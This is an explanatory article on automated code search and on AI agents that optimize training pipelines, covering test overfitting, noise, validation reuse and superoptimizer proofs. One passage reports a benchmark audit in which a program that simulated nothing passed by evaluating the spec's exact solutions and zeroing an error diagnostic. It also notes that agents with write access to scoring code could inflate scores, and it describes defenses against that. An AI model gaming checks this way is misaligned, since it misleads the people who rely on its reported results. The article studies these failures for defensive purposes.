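# What the history of automated code search predicts about AI agents that improve training pipelines

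## How automated code search works and what a training pipeline offers it

Automated code search is any procedure that generates many versions of a program, scores them by machine and keeps the best. Programmers have used it since the 1980s, at first to shorten fragments of machine code, and later to speed up numerical routines and to repair or trim whole applications. Since 2023, language models have proposed many of the changes. AI agents are language models that edit code, run experiments and choose the next step without a person involved in each round. They now apply code search to the code that trains AI models. In autoresearch, the best-known small example, an agent edits a training script overnight and tests its changes in five-minute trials (Karpathy, 2026). When an agent reports a faster or better pipeline, someone has to decide how much of the gain is real and whether it will hold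 on a new machine or with a larger model. The history of code search is the best guide available for these decisions, though it may be a poor one in places.

### The loop

A search has four parts: a starting program, a generator of variants of that program, a harness (the tests, timers and scoring code that check whether a variant is correct and better) and a rule for what to keep.

The oldest example is the program described in *Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987), which takes a short piece of machine code and looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes the same function. The generator enumerates every combination of instructions from a chosen table, in order of length. The harness runs each candidate on a few inputs and compares the outputs with the original's. The search stops at the first match, since it has already tried everything shorter. A compiler had produced nine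 instructions for the function that returns 1, 0 or −1 according to the sign of a number, and the search found a version with four.

The test inputs for that function began with −1000, 0 and 456, which quickly eliminate programs that always give the same answer or return their argument unchanged. The rest were the integers from −1024 to 1024, about two thousand of the four billion values a 32-bit number can take. Massalin's first version compared programs exactly, using Boolean logic, and checked about 40 a second. Testing on sample inputs raised this to 50,000 and made it practical to search for programs of a dozen instructions. Massalin then dropped the exact comparison and read the surviving programs by hand, and had not yet found a wrong one. Later superoptimizers such as STOKE restored a proof of equivalence as the final step.

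An autotuner searches over settings or ready-made implementations of a routine by timing them on the target machine. *A Comprehensive Survey of Benchmarks for Automated Improvement of Software's Non-Functional Properties* (2022) classes edits to settings as configuration-based, because they change parameter values only at decision points the programmer has already marked. Genetic improvement is not limited to those points. It uses evolutionary search, or simpler local search, to change the text of existing software. According to *Speeding up Genetic Improvement via Regression Test Selection* (Guizzo, Williams and colleagues, 2024), the algorithm assumes that a variant behaves as before if it passes the whole test suite, and often measures the variant's speed by how long those same tests take to run.

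| Family | Starting program | Generator | Harness | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superoptimizer | A few machine instructions | Enumeration or random edits | Test inputs, then a proof or a human reader | The shortest or fastest match |
| Autotuner | A routine with adjustable settings | New values for the settings | A timer on the target machine | The fastest setting |
| Genetic improvement | An existing application | Random edits and recombinations | The application's test suite and a timer | Passing variants with better scores, as parents of the next round |
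| Agent | A code repository and written instructions | A language model that sees the code and earlier results | Tests, timers, training runs | Usually the new best, sometimes a whole population |

Language models changed the generator most. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) pairs models that propose code with automated evaluators. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the cycle. A person supplies instructions, an initial program and an evaluator. The system then adds earlier programs from a database to a prompt, the model writes a modification, and the system compiles and scores it. Only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database. *Assured LLM-Based Software Engineering* (2024) treats this kind of search as genetic improvement in which a language model supplies the edits, and *GEAR* (2026) puts a genetic population inside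 an autoresearch-style training loop. The rows of the table therefore overlap a good deal.

Other agents keep only the current best version of the code. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that works on production pipelines at LinkedIn. It typically runs four experiments at a time, each on its own copy of the current best code. When all have finished, a separate program promotes the best one if it beats the current model. After the search, the result is compared once with the original on a test held out from the search. Of 100 pipelines, 28 improved on this test. The other 72 include both searches that found no gain and searches whose gain disappeared on the test, so the figure doesn't measure how often a reported gain is false.

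In practice, these searches differ in how long it takes to test one candidate. Massalin's harness tested 50,000 a second. Genetic improvement has to run a test suite for every variant and can take days on a fairly small program, so Guizzo and colleagues tried running only the tests that an edit could affect. The better of their two tools cut the time by a median of 31%. According to *InfraRSI* (2026), which presents an agent system for speeding up distributed training, a typical search over a single GPU routine takes hundreds or thousands of runs, while a search over training infrastructure takes 10 to 20. With so few trials, fewer candidates will score well by luck, but there is also little room to repeat a measurement.

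### The layers of a training pipeline

A training pipeline is all the code that turns data into a trained model. Its core is a cycle that repeats many thousands of times. Each cycle takes a batch of examples, computes the model's predictions and their loss (a number for how wrong they are), computes gradients (how the loss changes with each model parameter), and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. MLSysBook's *AI Training* puts one run of a large language model at roughly 10²³ arithmetic operations, spread over up to thousands of devices. At that scale, saving even a few percent of the computation is worth a search.

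A training pipeline begins with the data loader, which reads examples, converts them to numbers, shuffles them and groups them into batches. A search can change how many processes do this, how far ahead they read and what they cache. These changes often yield little, and *InfraRSI* puts the effect of settings such as the number of worker threads below 1%. A search can also change which data the model sees and in what proportions, which matters far more.

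The next level down consists of kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU or similar chip. A search can rewrite a kernel, fuse several into one so that intermediate results stay on the chip, lower the numerical precision, or pick another algorithm for the same operation. In *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019) counted roughly ten algorithms in NVIDIA's cuDNN library for one pass of one type of layer. Kernel searches have a clear score in running time, and *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) describes kernels as a particularly active target for searches driven by language models.

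Parallelism covers how the pipeline splits the model and the batch across GPUs, how the GPUs exchange results, and what each holds in memory. Changes to these interact, so a search that judges each change by itself can miss good combinations. On a 26-billion-parameter model, *InfraRSI*'s agent gained speed by switching off recomputation, which saves memory by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. On its own, that change exceeded GPU memory by 18 GiB. Compiling the model hung when combined with the default fused kernels. Judged separately, both changes would have been rejected, but with those kernels off and the attention code rewritten, they worked together and training ran 2.75 times as fast.

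The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, and the schedule sets the learning rate, or step size, over the course of the run. A search can tune the numerical settings of either or replace the update rule. Batch size affects both optimization and parallelism, since large batches keep more chips busy but the model may learn less from each example. Mattson and colleagues report that an image classifier needed about 64 passes over its data at a batch size of 4K and more than 80 at 16K. The larger batch therefore required some 30% more computation to reach the same accuracy.

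A model's architecture is the number of layers it has, their width, and how they connect. The improvements a search finds here can be simple. One automated search at LinkedIn widened two hidden layers of a small classifier from 24 and 12 units to 64 and 32, and the classifier's main held-out accuracy metric rose by 1.2%.

The last part of the pipeline is evaluation, the code that scores the result. A search can change what the pipeline measures, which data it uses for the measurement, or how the finished model produces its answers. Another LinkedIn result, a 9.3% improvement in a recommender's recall, came from a set of changes that included averaging four passes of the finished model at prediction time. An agent with write access to the scoring code could also raise the score without changing the model. *InfraRSI* therefore records fingerprints of the evaluation, loss and timing files before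 the search starts. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten training tasks for agents, gives the agent no access to the final evaluator.

### Running faster and learning differently

Some of these edits, such as fusing kernels or changing how work is split across GPUs, should produce the same outputs faster. Anyone can check these output-preserving edits by running the old and new code on the same inputs and comparing the outputs, often within seconds. Other edits, such as a new data mixture, optimizer or layer, are output-changing because they alter what the model learns. The only way to test them is to train the model and see how it performs.

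MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark for training speed, requires entries in its closed division to be mathematically equivalent to a reference implementation, while its open division allows other models and optimizers. Even in the closed division, entrants may vary batch size and numerical precision, among other things, according to a talk by Kanter on the rules. Both can affect learning, so the benchmark scores entries on the time they take to reach a fixed quality rather than the speed of each training step.

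Computers round, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different sum, and two correct kernels seldom agree to the last digit. A test that compares their outputs therefore needs a tolerance, and a tolerance wide enough for rounding will also admit small errors. Some of those errors matter only much later in training. Mattson and colleagues note that the error curves of two precision choices may separate only after tens of passes over the data.

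The other trouble is code that is equivalent under the test conditions and different elsewhere. Mattson and colleagues give a neat case. Many optimizers use momentum, a running sum *m* of past gradients. The Caffe framework computed

*m* ← α*m* + η*g*, then *w* ← *w* − *m*

while PyTorch and TensorFlow compute

*m* ← α*m* + *g*, then *w* ← *w* − η*m*

where *w* is a parameter, *g* its gradient, α the share of the old sum that carries over and η the learning rate. As long as η stays constant, Caffe's *m* is just η times the other, and the parameters come out the same. Now let the schedule cut η tenfold. In PyTorch's version the whole step shrinks at once; in Caffe's, the old gradients inside *m* keep their former size and fade over the following steps. A comparison at a constant learning rate would pass a swap of one for the other. The difference is often tiny, but with larger batches it can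 hinder training.

Chi and colleagues divide changes somewhat differently, separating how a run is executed from how the model learns. They count hyperparameters (numbers such as the learning rate, which the algorithm takes as given) as part of execution. Of the 263 submissions in their study that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure alone and adjusted settings such as training budgets, hyperparameters and model capacity. Many of those edits still produce a different model, so for checking purposes they are output-changing.

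### Validation loss, seed and baseline

Most searches judge output-changing variants by validation loss, the loss on examples kept out of training, where lower is better. But validation loss becomes part of the harness once a search has used it to choose among variants, so a fair final comparison needs data that played no part in the choice.

The random seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the parameters' starting values and the order of the data. Identical code with two seeds gives two slightly different models, so a variant can score better by luck. Fixing the seed does not always help, since Mattson and colleagues saw considerable variation in a Go-playing model even between runs with the same seed. To reduce the noise, MLPerf required five runs for vision tasks and ten for the rest, dropped the fastest and slowest, and averaged the others. MLCommons' *Benchmark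 Suite Results* puts the remaining noise at very roughly ±2.5% for imaging benchmarks and ±5% for the others. *TurboEvolve* (2026) notes that the search itself also varies from run to run, which makes it expensive to verify that one search method beats another.

A baseline is what a variant has to beat. Chi and colleagues use a strict one, the repository's original code rerun on the same hardware with the same training budget and evaluator. *InfraRSI* does the same for speed, running the winner and the original back to back on the same GPUs, because timing noise ranged from 0.04% on dedicated machines to over 6% on shared ones. Re-validation means measuring a kept variant again with fresh runs, to remove the luck that helped select it. It doesn't correct for a weak baseline. For example, the 2.75-fold speedup was measured against a setup that had been using 6.4% of its chips' peak arithmetic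 throughput.

### Three ways to fail

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to shorten the training step of a small language model. Each step takes 100 milliseconds, much of it spent waiting for the data loader. The harness trains for 200 steps on a sample file, checks that the loss stays within 1% of the baseline's, and times the steps.

The agent's first variant saves every processed document to disk. The harness reads the same sample file in each trial, so from the second trial on the loader reuses the saved documents, and the step time falls to 70 milliseconds. In the real run nearly every document is new, so the step takes 100 milliseconds again. This is overfitting the harness, which means scoring well on the checks used in the search without being better, or correct, outside them. Timing the variant on a file the search had never read would have shown the problem.

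The engineer switches to fresh files. The next variant reads documents in the order they are stored on disk, instead of at random like the old loader. Steps now take 75 milliseconds on any file, and the loss after 200 steps looks fine. But the disk holds encyclopedia articles first and computer code last, so the full run trains on one kind of text at a time and ends with a worse validation loss. The pipeline depended on well-mixed batches, but no test or specification recorded this. Such a property is an unstated invariant. Once written down, it can become an ordinary check. *InfraRSI* has sixteen such checks, including checks on the number of tokens per update and the number of optimizer steps. Its automated checks still missed variants that pushed part of an update past the end of the timed window, but a review of the source code caught them.

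A third variant reads large blocks in disk order and shuffles them in memory. Steps take 80 milliseconds, the batches are well mixed, and a full training run matches the baseline. The team then moves to a model ten times the size. Each step now needs 900 milliseconds of computation, which is long enough for even the old loader to prepare the next batch in the background, so the new loader saves no time. The variant was correct and the original measurement was accurate, but the gain did not transfer, meaning that it did not persist when the hardware, inputs or model size changed. A change that speeds up training in one setting can also slow it down in another. *InfraRSI* reports that splitting the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter model across two GPUs sped up training by 24% on NVIDIA's H20 chip but slowed it by 4% on the H100, where faster arithmetic made communication between the GPUs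 the larger bottleneck.

The evidence on how often these things happen is uneven. A proof of equivalence covers every input, but it works only for short code and is only as reliable as the formal model of the machine. Held-out tests and expert audits of kept variants measure failure rates, but only for faults that the tests or auditors can detect. Reruns on other machines or at other model sizes measure transfer directly. Agent benchmarks provide controlled comparisons, mostly on small models with short budgets. Production reports are the best source on the size of gains in real systems, but companies choose which ones to publish, and Ray and colleagues warn that a model with better offline scores can behave differently under live traffic. Case reports of broken invariants describe individual failures in detail but don't show how many similar searches succeeded.

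## What passing finite tests and noisy timings can show in theory

Program equivalence is undecidable in general, so no harness can decide in every case whether a variant computes the same function as the original. To see why, take any program P that needs no input, and write a second program that runs P, discards the result and returns 0. P eventually stops if and only if this second program is equivalent to one that just returns 0. A harness that could always decide equivalence could therefore tell whether any such P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that. Equivalence is decidable for some restricted kinds of code, such as short runs of machine instructions without loops, so some superoptimizers can finish with a proof. Most other searches have to rely on tests.

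### What a passed test shows

Suppose a variant gives the wrong output on a fraction *e* of inputs, and the harness tries *n* inputs drawn independently from those the program will meet in use. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *e*, so the variant passes all of them with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

With *e* = 1% and *n* = 100, this is about 37%. Of 1,000 such variants, some 366 survive.

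The same formula gives the number of tests that must pass to rule out a fault. The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates that if a bug appears in 10% of runs, it takes 44 runs without a failure to reduce the chance of missing it to 1%. A bug that appears in 1% of runs needs 459, and one that appears once in a million needs about 4.6 million. *STADS* (2018), which estimates the risk that remains after testing, quotes the software researchers Hamlet and Voas, who doubted that random testing could establish even a million to a hundred million failure-free executions in a reasonable time. A large training run may read billions of records, so a data loader that damages one in a million would damage thousands of them and still pass almost any test suite.

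The probability that a surviving variant is correct also depends on the share of generated variants that were correct. Suppose 10 of 1,000 variants are correct and the other 990 are wrong on 1% of inputs. All 10 pass the 100 tests, but so do about 362 of the others, so 97% of the survivors are wrong. Generating 10,000 variants would multiply both groups by ten and leave that share unchanged. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument about language models that keep writing programs until one passes. Extra attempts cannot lower the probability that a passing program is wrong, so weak tests limit accuracy however many programs the model writes. More tests do help, and with 1,000 independent tests instead of 100, probably none of the 990 wrong variants would pass.

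### Why a search finds the gaps

Real tests are rarely independent samples of the inputs a program meets in use. Massalin's test inputs all lay between −1024 and 1024, so a program that failed only outside that range would have passed. Tests also tend to resemble one another. If a suite of 100 tests consists of ten groups of ten near-identical tests, the variant that is wrong on 1% of inputs survives about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Having a language model write more tests may not fix this. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) reports that the errors in model-written code cluster tightly, and that model-written test suites reflect the same patterns and miss many of the bugs in human-written code.

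The search also selects variants rather than drawing them at random. It keeps the fastest program that passes, and one easy way to make a program faster is to leave out work that the tests don't check. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an extreme case from an audit of its own benchmark. One task asked for a fluid-flow simulator, and the harness gave full marks to a 134-line program that simulated nothing. The program evaluated the exact solutions printed in the task's specification and set an error diagnostic to zero. The audit could not establish whether the agent meant to cheat, but a search can favor such programs without any intent to cheat, because its selection rule keeps shortcuts that pass and score well.

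Stroebl and colleagues measured this on small programming tasks, using a benchmark's original tests as the filter and a much larger hidden set to check the programs that passed. Passing programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. When wrong programs carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even with free computation. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a passing answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. The models date from 2024 and earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the argument applies to any generator whose harness can pass wrong programs.

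### The best of 700 useless changes

Timings and validation losses are also noisy, so even a correct variant can look better than it is. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, which takes about two and a half days at five minutes each, and none has any effect. Each score then differs from the baseline only by noise. Assume that the noise is normally distributed and that the baseline's score is known precisely from many runs. If a single change has probability *p* of scoring more than *z* standard deviations above the baseline, the chance that none of the 700 does is (1 − *p*)⁷⁰⁰. This falls to one half when *p* is about 0.1%, which corresponds to *z* = 3.1. The best of the 700 scores is also about 3.1 standard deviations above the baseline on average. With timing noise of 1%, the best variant would appear about 3% faster although nothing had improved.

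Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It grows slowly with the number of attempts. The best of 20 useless changes looks about 1.9 standard deviations better, and the best of 10,000 looks about 3.9 better. A search over 10 to 20 infrastructure changes, like *InfraRSI*'s, therefore avoids only part of it.

If some changes do have real effects, part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, apply a standard result to systems that rewrite their own instructions. When real effects average zero, have standard deviation *s*, and come with measurement noise *e*, the winner's expected real gain is its measured gain multiplied by

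*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

If *s* is half the noise of a single run, the factor is one fifth, so four fifths of the winner's apparent gain is luck. Averaging several runs per change divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs. The table compares three ways to use about 700 runs, with gains measured in standard deviations of single-run noise.

| Changes tried | Runs per change | Winner's measured gain | Winner's real gain |
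|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.70 |
| 175 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.95 |
| 44 | 16 | 1.2 | 0.98 |

In this case, testing fewer changes with more runs each finds a better change and estimates its effect more accurately. If real effects were twice as large as the noise, testing more changes with one run each would find the better one.

Re-validation takes less compute because only the winner and the baseline need new runs, and the new measurement is right on average. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused test items took a tenth as much compute as the search and removed the average bias. The typical error fell from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7, which is still about as large as many of the gains. If an engineer re-measures ten finalists and picks the best, the winner's curse returns, though it is smaller.

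A stricter threshold also helps, but it rejects more real improvements. If each useless change has a 5% chance of acceptance, 700 of them yield about 35 false gains. Reducing the chance of even one false gain to 5% requires a threshold of 3.8 standard deviations. A change with a real gain of 3 standard deviations would then pass only 21% of the time. With four runs per change, it would pass 99% of the time, so a strict threshold works best with repeated runs.

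### When every apparent gain is kept

Agents that build on the current best version make this kind of decision hundreds of times in a row, and how the errors add up depends on how the agent records scores. Suppose it compares each new score with the stored score of its current best. Among useless changes, the *k*-th is kept only if it beats the baseline and all *k* − 1 changes before it, which has probability 1/(*k* + 1). Across 700 useless changes, the agent therefore keeps about six and reports a total gain of about 3.1 standard deviations of noise. The inflated score can then block real improvements. A change that is truly better by one standard deviation is accepted only if noise raises its score by another 2.1, which has a 2% chance of happening. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in.

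Rerunning the current best for every comparison removes that barrier, but a change with no effect then passes half the time. Over 700 trials of such changes, the agent keeps about 350 and logs a gain for each. If every change instead made the code worse by a tenth of the noise in one comparison, 46% would still pass, and after 700 trials the code would be worse by 32 times that noise.

In *PACE*, Shawn (2026) saw a mild version of this in small language models that edited their own prompts and scored each edit on the same 40 problems. When no real gain was available, the models kept 13 to 21 edits per run. On separate problems, 72% to 100% of these edits did not help, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy. Shawn's remedy is a betting game that runs the old and new prompts on the same problems and counts only those that exactly one prompt gets right. The test starts with one unit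 of money, bets half its money on the new prompt at each counted problem, and accepts the edit only if the money reaches 20. A useless edit has at most a 5% chance of being accepted, no matter when the test stops. That limit applies to each edit separately, so 700 useless edits could still produce as many as 35 false acceptances.

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead limit the chance of error across the whole run. The *k*-th attempt to confirm a change gets an error allowance of 0.05/[*k*(*k* + 1)], so the allowances never add up to more than 5%. They tested this on a numerical integration program with known true scores. A quick screen on eight samples accepted at least one change that didn't help in 76.5% of 2,000 simulated runs. Confirming changes on fresh samples accepted none, but took 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each change did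 just as well and used fewer evaluations. The shrinking allowance also makes small gains hard to detect. In one calculation, the chance of detecting a weak improvement was 29% under the plain test, but only 5% under the shrinking allowance by the tenth attempt.

It is less clear whether stricter acceptance produces a better final system. In a pre-registered study, Hu and Tang ran 32 matched pairs of searches with only 16 test items. Searches that had to confirm each gain on separate items ended 1.6 points below those that kept every apparent gain, a difference within the noise. Searches that used a rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below. These searches edited short instructions rather than code, and most of the improvement came early, so a cautious rule could miss much of it. The result is still a reason not to expect a stricter rule to help overall. A separate final measurement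 corrects the reported gain without slowing the search.

### One validation set, used many times

Reusing a validation set adds a subtler bias, because each result influences what the search tries next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using examples with 10,000 random attributes and labels assigned by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time. Their simulated analyst picked 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and a holdout set of 10,000 examples, and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the holdout set and 50% on new data.

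Their fix gives the analyst less information. It compares a model's training score with its holdout score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. The analyst can then use the same holdout set for a huge number of queries, provided few of them reveal overfitting.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for machine learning competitions. The leaderboard publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They tested it against an attacker who submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score above one half, and takes a majority vote among them. On an ordinary leaderboard with *n* hidden labels, *k* such submissions can inflate the score by an amount that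 grows like √(*k*/*n*). If models are chosen without looking at earlier scores, the error is only about √(log(*k*)/*n*), according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019). Leaving out constant factors, 700 submissions and 4,000 labels give 42 percentage points for the attack and 4 for independent choices. The Ladder's guaranteed error also grows only with the logarithm of *k*, though it shrinks more slowly as labels are added.

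Two 2019 studies found that years of reuse had damaged the field's best-known test sets much less than the theory suggested it might have. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on one and 11% to 14% on the other. But the ranking of the models barely changed, and newer models, which had had more opportunity to overfit, lost less accuracy than older ones. The paper concluded that the new images were slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final scores in 120 competitions on the Kaggle platform. Among the top entries, any overfitting typically changed accuracy by less than 1%. The exceptions included a competition with a public test set of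 90 examples and one whose data came from only seven people.

Researchers have offered several reasons. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* points out that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, so testing a thousand of them carries much less risk of overfitting than testing a thousand unrelated ones. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the worst-case bias shrinks as the number of possible labels grows. Blum and Hardt had noted that people who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. The reassuring view has mostly lasted. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were deeply surprised that reuse had not been the main problem. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter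 Optimization* (2025) is more mixed. It found that in about 40% of runs, searches over model settings had followed the validation score to a worse choice, though repeated cross-validation reduced this substantially.

These findings carry over to agents only where the conditions match. When Hu and Tang's searches reused 16 test items, their final scores were 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy; with 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. An agent that reads every score in its log, or the individual examples it got wrong, has information that the Ladder would withhold. Language-model training usually has plenty of validation text, which limits overfitting to reused test items. More text doesn't correct for a lucky seed, because a model that trained unusually well by chance will do well on fresh text too. An edit that changes outputs therefore needs to be tested with new seeds as well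 as new data.

### From a faster routine to a faster run

Even a correct and accurately measured speedup may matter little to the whole pipeline. Suppose a routine takes a share *p* of the run time and a search makes it *s* times as fast. The rest still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, so the new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the overall speedup is

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued for in 1967. A routine that takes 5% of the run time and becomes 1.23 times as fast saves 0.05 × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.9% of the total. Google DeepMind's figures for AlphaEvolve, a 23% faster kernel and 1% off Gemini's training time, are consistent with this. Deleting the routine could save no more than 5%. The law also assumes that nothing else runs at the same time. If the routine finishes in the background while the GPU is busy, speeding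 it up saves nothing.

Small overall savings are also hard to confirm. The routine in the example takes 19% less time after the change, which is obvious in a benchmark with 1% noise. If timings of the full pipeline are equally noisy, engineers need about 21 runs each of the old and new versions for the 0.9% saving to be three standard deviations above zero. They therefore have good reason to time the routine by itself, but then they have to infer the effect on the full run.

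### The numbers theory can't supply

All these formulas depend on quantities that have to be measured: how many variants are wrong, on what share of inputs they fail, how much the tests overlap, and how large real improvements are compared with the noise. The results vary enormously with these quantities. In the example with 10 correct variants in 1,000, 97% of the variants that passed the 100 tests were wrong. If half the variants were correct and the others failed on 10% of inputs, the same tests would let a wrong variant through in only about one in 75 searches of 1,000 variants. The theory does not show which case is closer to a real search over kernels, applications or training code.

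## Superoptimizers that prove their results equivalent

If a checker proves that a variant gives the same output as the original on every input, it doesn't matter how many wrong variants the search generated or how much its tests overlapped. Superoptimizers, which began with Massalin's program, have relied on such proofs more than any other kind of code search. But two influential early ones used only tests, and the later proofs cover less than the word "equivalent" suggests.

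### Searches that relied on tests

The number of instruction sequences that Massalin's 1987 superoptimizer had to try grew exponentially with their length. To shorten the search, Massalin kept tables of instruction combinations that have a shorter equivalent, such as two identical moves in a row, and skipped sequences containing them because the shortest program can't include one. Finding a 12-instruction program still took several hours on a 16 MHz computer. The superoptimizer mostly couldn't handle code that follows pointers, because a pointer may refer to any location in memory and an exact model would have to include all of it. Massalin found the tool most useful as an aid to assembly programmers, and used it to help fit C's printf function into 500 bytes.

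The search's results were the shortest possible only with the instructions in its table. For multiplying by 625, it found a sequence of seven instructions. Granlund and Kenner noticed in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* that six are enough, because an instruction meant for computing addresses can multiply by five, and 625 is 5⁴.

Granlund and Kenner wrote the GNU superoptimizer in 1992. They wanted the C compiler GCC to replace conditional jumps, which can stall a processor, with short runs of arithmetic. Their program simulated each instruction in C, so it could find code for chips other than the one it ran on. It too relied on test inputs. For IBM's RS/6000 chip, it found sequences of three instructions or fewer for all 16 basic comparisons. Some of the chip's architects had believed many of these sequences did not exist. For example, two instructions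 can test whether *x* is zero. The first computes −*x* and sets the carry flag only if *x* is zero. The second adds *x*, −*x* and the carry, which leaves just the carry.

Granlund and Kenner ran the search outside the compiler. They picked the most convenient of the sequences the search found and wrote each one into GCC as a pattern, which the compiler applied wherever it matched. People as well as tests therefore had a chance to catch a wrong sequence. The gains depended on the chip. A planned successor dropped three of the instructions from its hardware, and without them each of the four signed comparisons needed a fourth instruction.

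### Solver proofs inside compilers

Bansal and Aiken's 2006 peephole superoptimizer, which replaced short instruction sequences with better ones, added a proof that each replacement was equivalent to the original. Quick tests eliminated most candidates, and the rest were checked by a SAT solver, which determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. The formula described both sequences bit by bit and could be satisfied only if some input made their outputs differ. The solver either found such an input or proved the sequences equivalent. The search ran once and stored its results in a database, so later compilations only had to look them up. The superoptimizer replaced sequences of up to six instructions with ones of up to three, and could sometimes make unoptimized GCC output about as good as GCC's output at its second optimization level.

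*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) presents Souper, a superoptimizer for the widely used compiler framework LLVM. Souper works on LLVM's intermediate representation, the form a program takes between source code and machine code. It uses one solver query to find a way to connect instructions that works for some input, and a second to check whether it works for all inputs. If the second query finds a counterexample, Souper rules out that arrangement and tries again. For example, it found that an 8-bit number shifted right by three places is zero exactly when the number is below 8.

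Compiler developers adopted some of Souper's findings by hand. The team extracted 15,846 distinct code fragments from the Windows kernel, and Souper found a more efficient version of 935 within a minute each. Microsoft's Visual C++ compiler already made many of these improvements. The team generalized 40 of the others, verified the general forms with a separate tool, and added them to the compiler. The kernel shrank by about 0.1% and a full Windows 10 build by about 0.02%.

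Souper can also run automatically during compilation. When Sasnauskas and colleagues tested this mode, they let Souper replace computations only with constants, which should almost never do harm. The Clang compiler built this way was 4.4% smaller but 2% slower, for reasons they could not identify. Of 12 standard benchmark programs, five became faster and seven slower, and the overall score fell from 36.3 to 36.0. The effect on code size was also uneven, because the replacements changed which functions later compiler stages copied into their callers. With that copying switched off, all 12 programs shrank. The equivalence proofs did not cover such interactions, which can be detected only by measuring the finished program.

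The proofs also depended on assumptions about the surrounding code. C and C++ leave some operations undefined, such as overflow in signed arithmetic, and an optimizer may assume that a program never performs them. Many programs perform them anyway and still work because their usual compiler happens to handle them harmlessly. These programs rely on an unstated invariant that Souper's optimizations could break. When the team ran LLVM's test suite on a build of LLVM optimized by Souper, 92 of about 17,000 tests failed. In every failure they inspected, LLVM itself had executed undefined behavior, though they could not rule out a defect in Souper. They traced one other incorrectly compiled program to a bug in the Z3 solver.

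### How STOKE searches

Enumeration limits a search to very short code. STOKE, a superoptimizer that Stanford researchers introduced in 2013, gives up the guarantee of finding the shortest program and samples longer ones at random. It scores each candidate *R* by

cost(*R*) = eq(*R*) + perf(*R*)

The correctness term, eq, counts the output bits that differ from the original's when the candidate runs on test inputs, and adds penalties for crashes and similar errors. A nearly correct program scores better than one that is mostly wrong, and a correct value in the wrong register adds only a small penalty. The speed term, perf, adds up each instruction's typical delay, because timing every candidate properly would take too long.

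Each step makes one random edit. It changes an instruction's operation or one of its operands, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction, possibly with nothing. STOKE keeps any edit that doesn't raise the cost. If the cost rises by Δ, it keeps the edit with probability

exp(−βΔ)

where β is a constant that sets how strict the search is. With β = 0.1, an edit that raises the cost by 10 survives 37% of the time, and one that raises it by 50 less than 1%. The search can therefore pass through slower or incorrect programs on the way to better ones.

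STOKE searches in two phases. The first starts from random code and ignores speed, to look for a different algorithm. The second starts from correct programs and scores candidates on both correctness and speed. The test harness can run between 1 and 10 million test cases a second, but a formal check can handle well below 1,000 programs a second, even when the code is modest in size. STOKE therefore saves the formal check for candidates that pass every test. The check uses Z3 to search for a starting machine state from which the candidate and the original program behave differently, and any such state becomes a new test. At the end, STOKE times the most promising programs on real hardware and returns the fastest.

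STOKE's best-known result is a version of OpenSSL's routine for Montgomery multiplication, a step in RSA encryption. It was 16 lines shorter than the code GCC produced at its -O3 optimization setting and ran 1.6 times as fast. It was also slightly faster than OpenSSL's handwritten assembly. GCC built a 128-bit product from four multiplications, while STOKE used a single hardware instruction and arranged the inputs to suit it. No series of small improvements leads from GCC's version to STOKE's, so the search needed the phase that starts from random code. The method worked only on code without loops.

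### What happened when students reran the tools

Three bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology retested STOKE and Souper in 2022. Kowalewski (2022) reran four of the original STOKE examples in *Evaluating STOKE*, comparing the results against GCC 4.9, the old version that STOKE requires. In the example that counts the 1s in a binary number, STOKE replaced 49 instructions with the processor's dedicated instruction for the task. This cut the running time by 10% to 14%, whereas Kowalewski cites a gain of more than 50% from the original paper. Two other examples showed no measurable gain.

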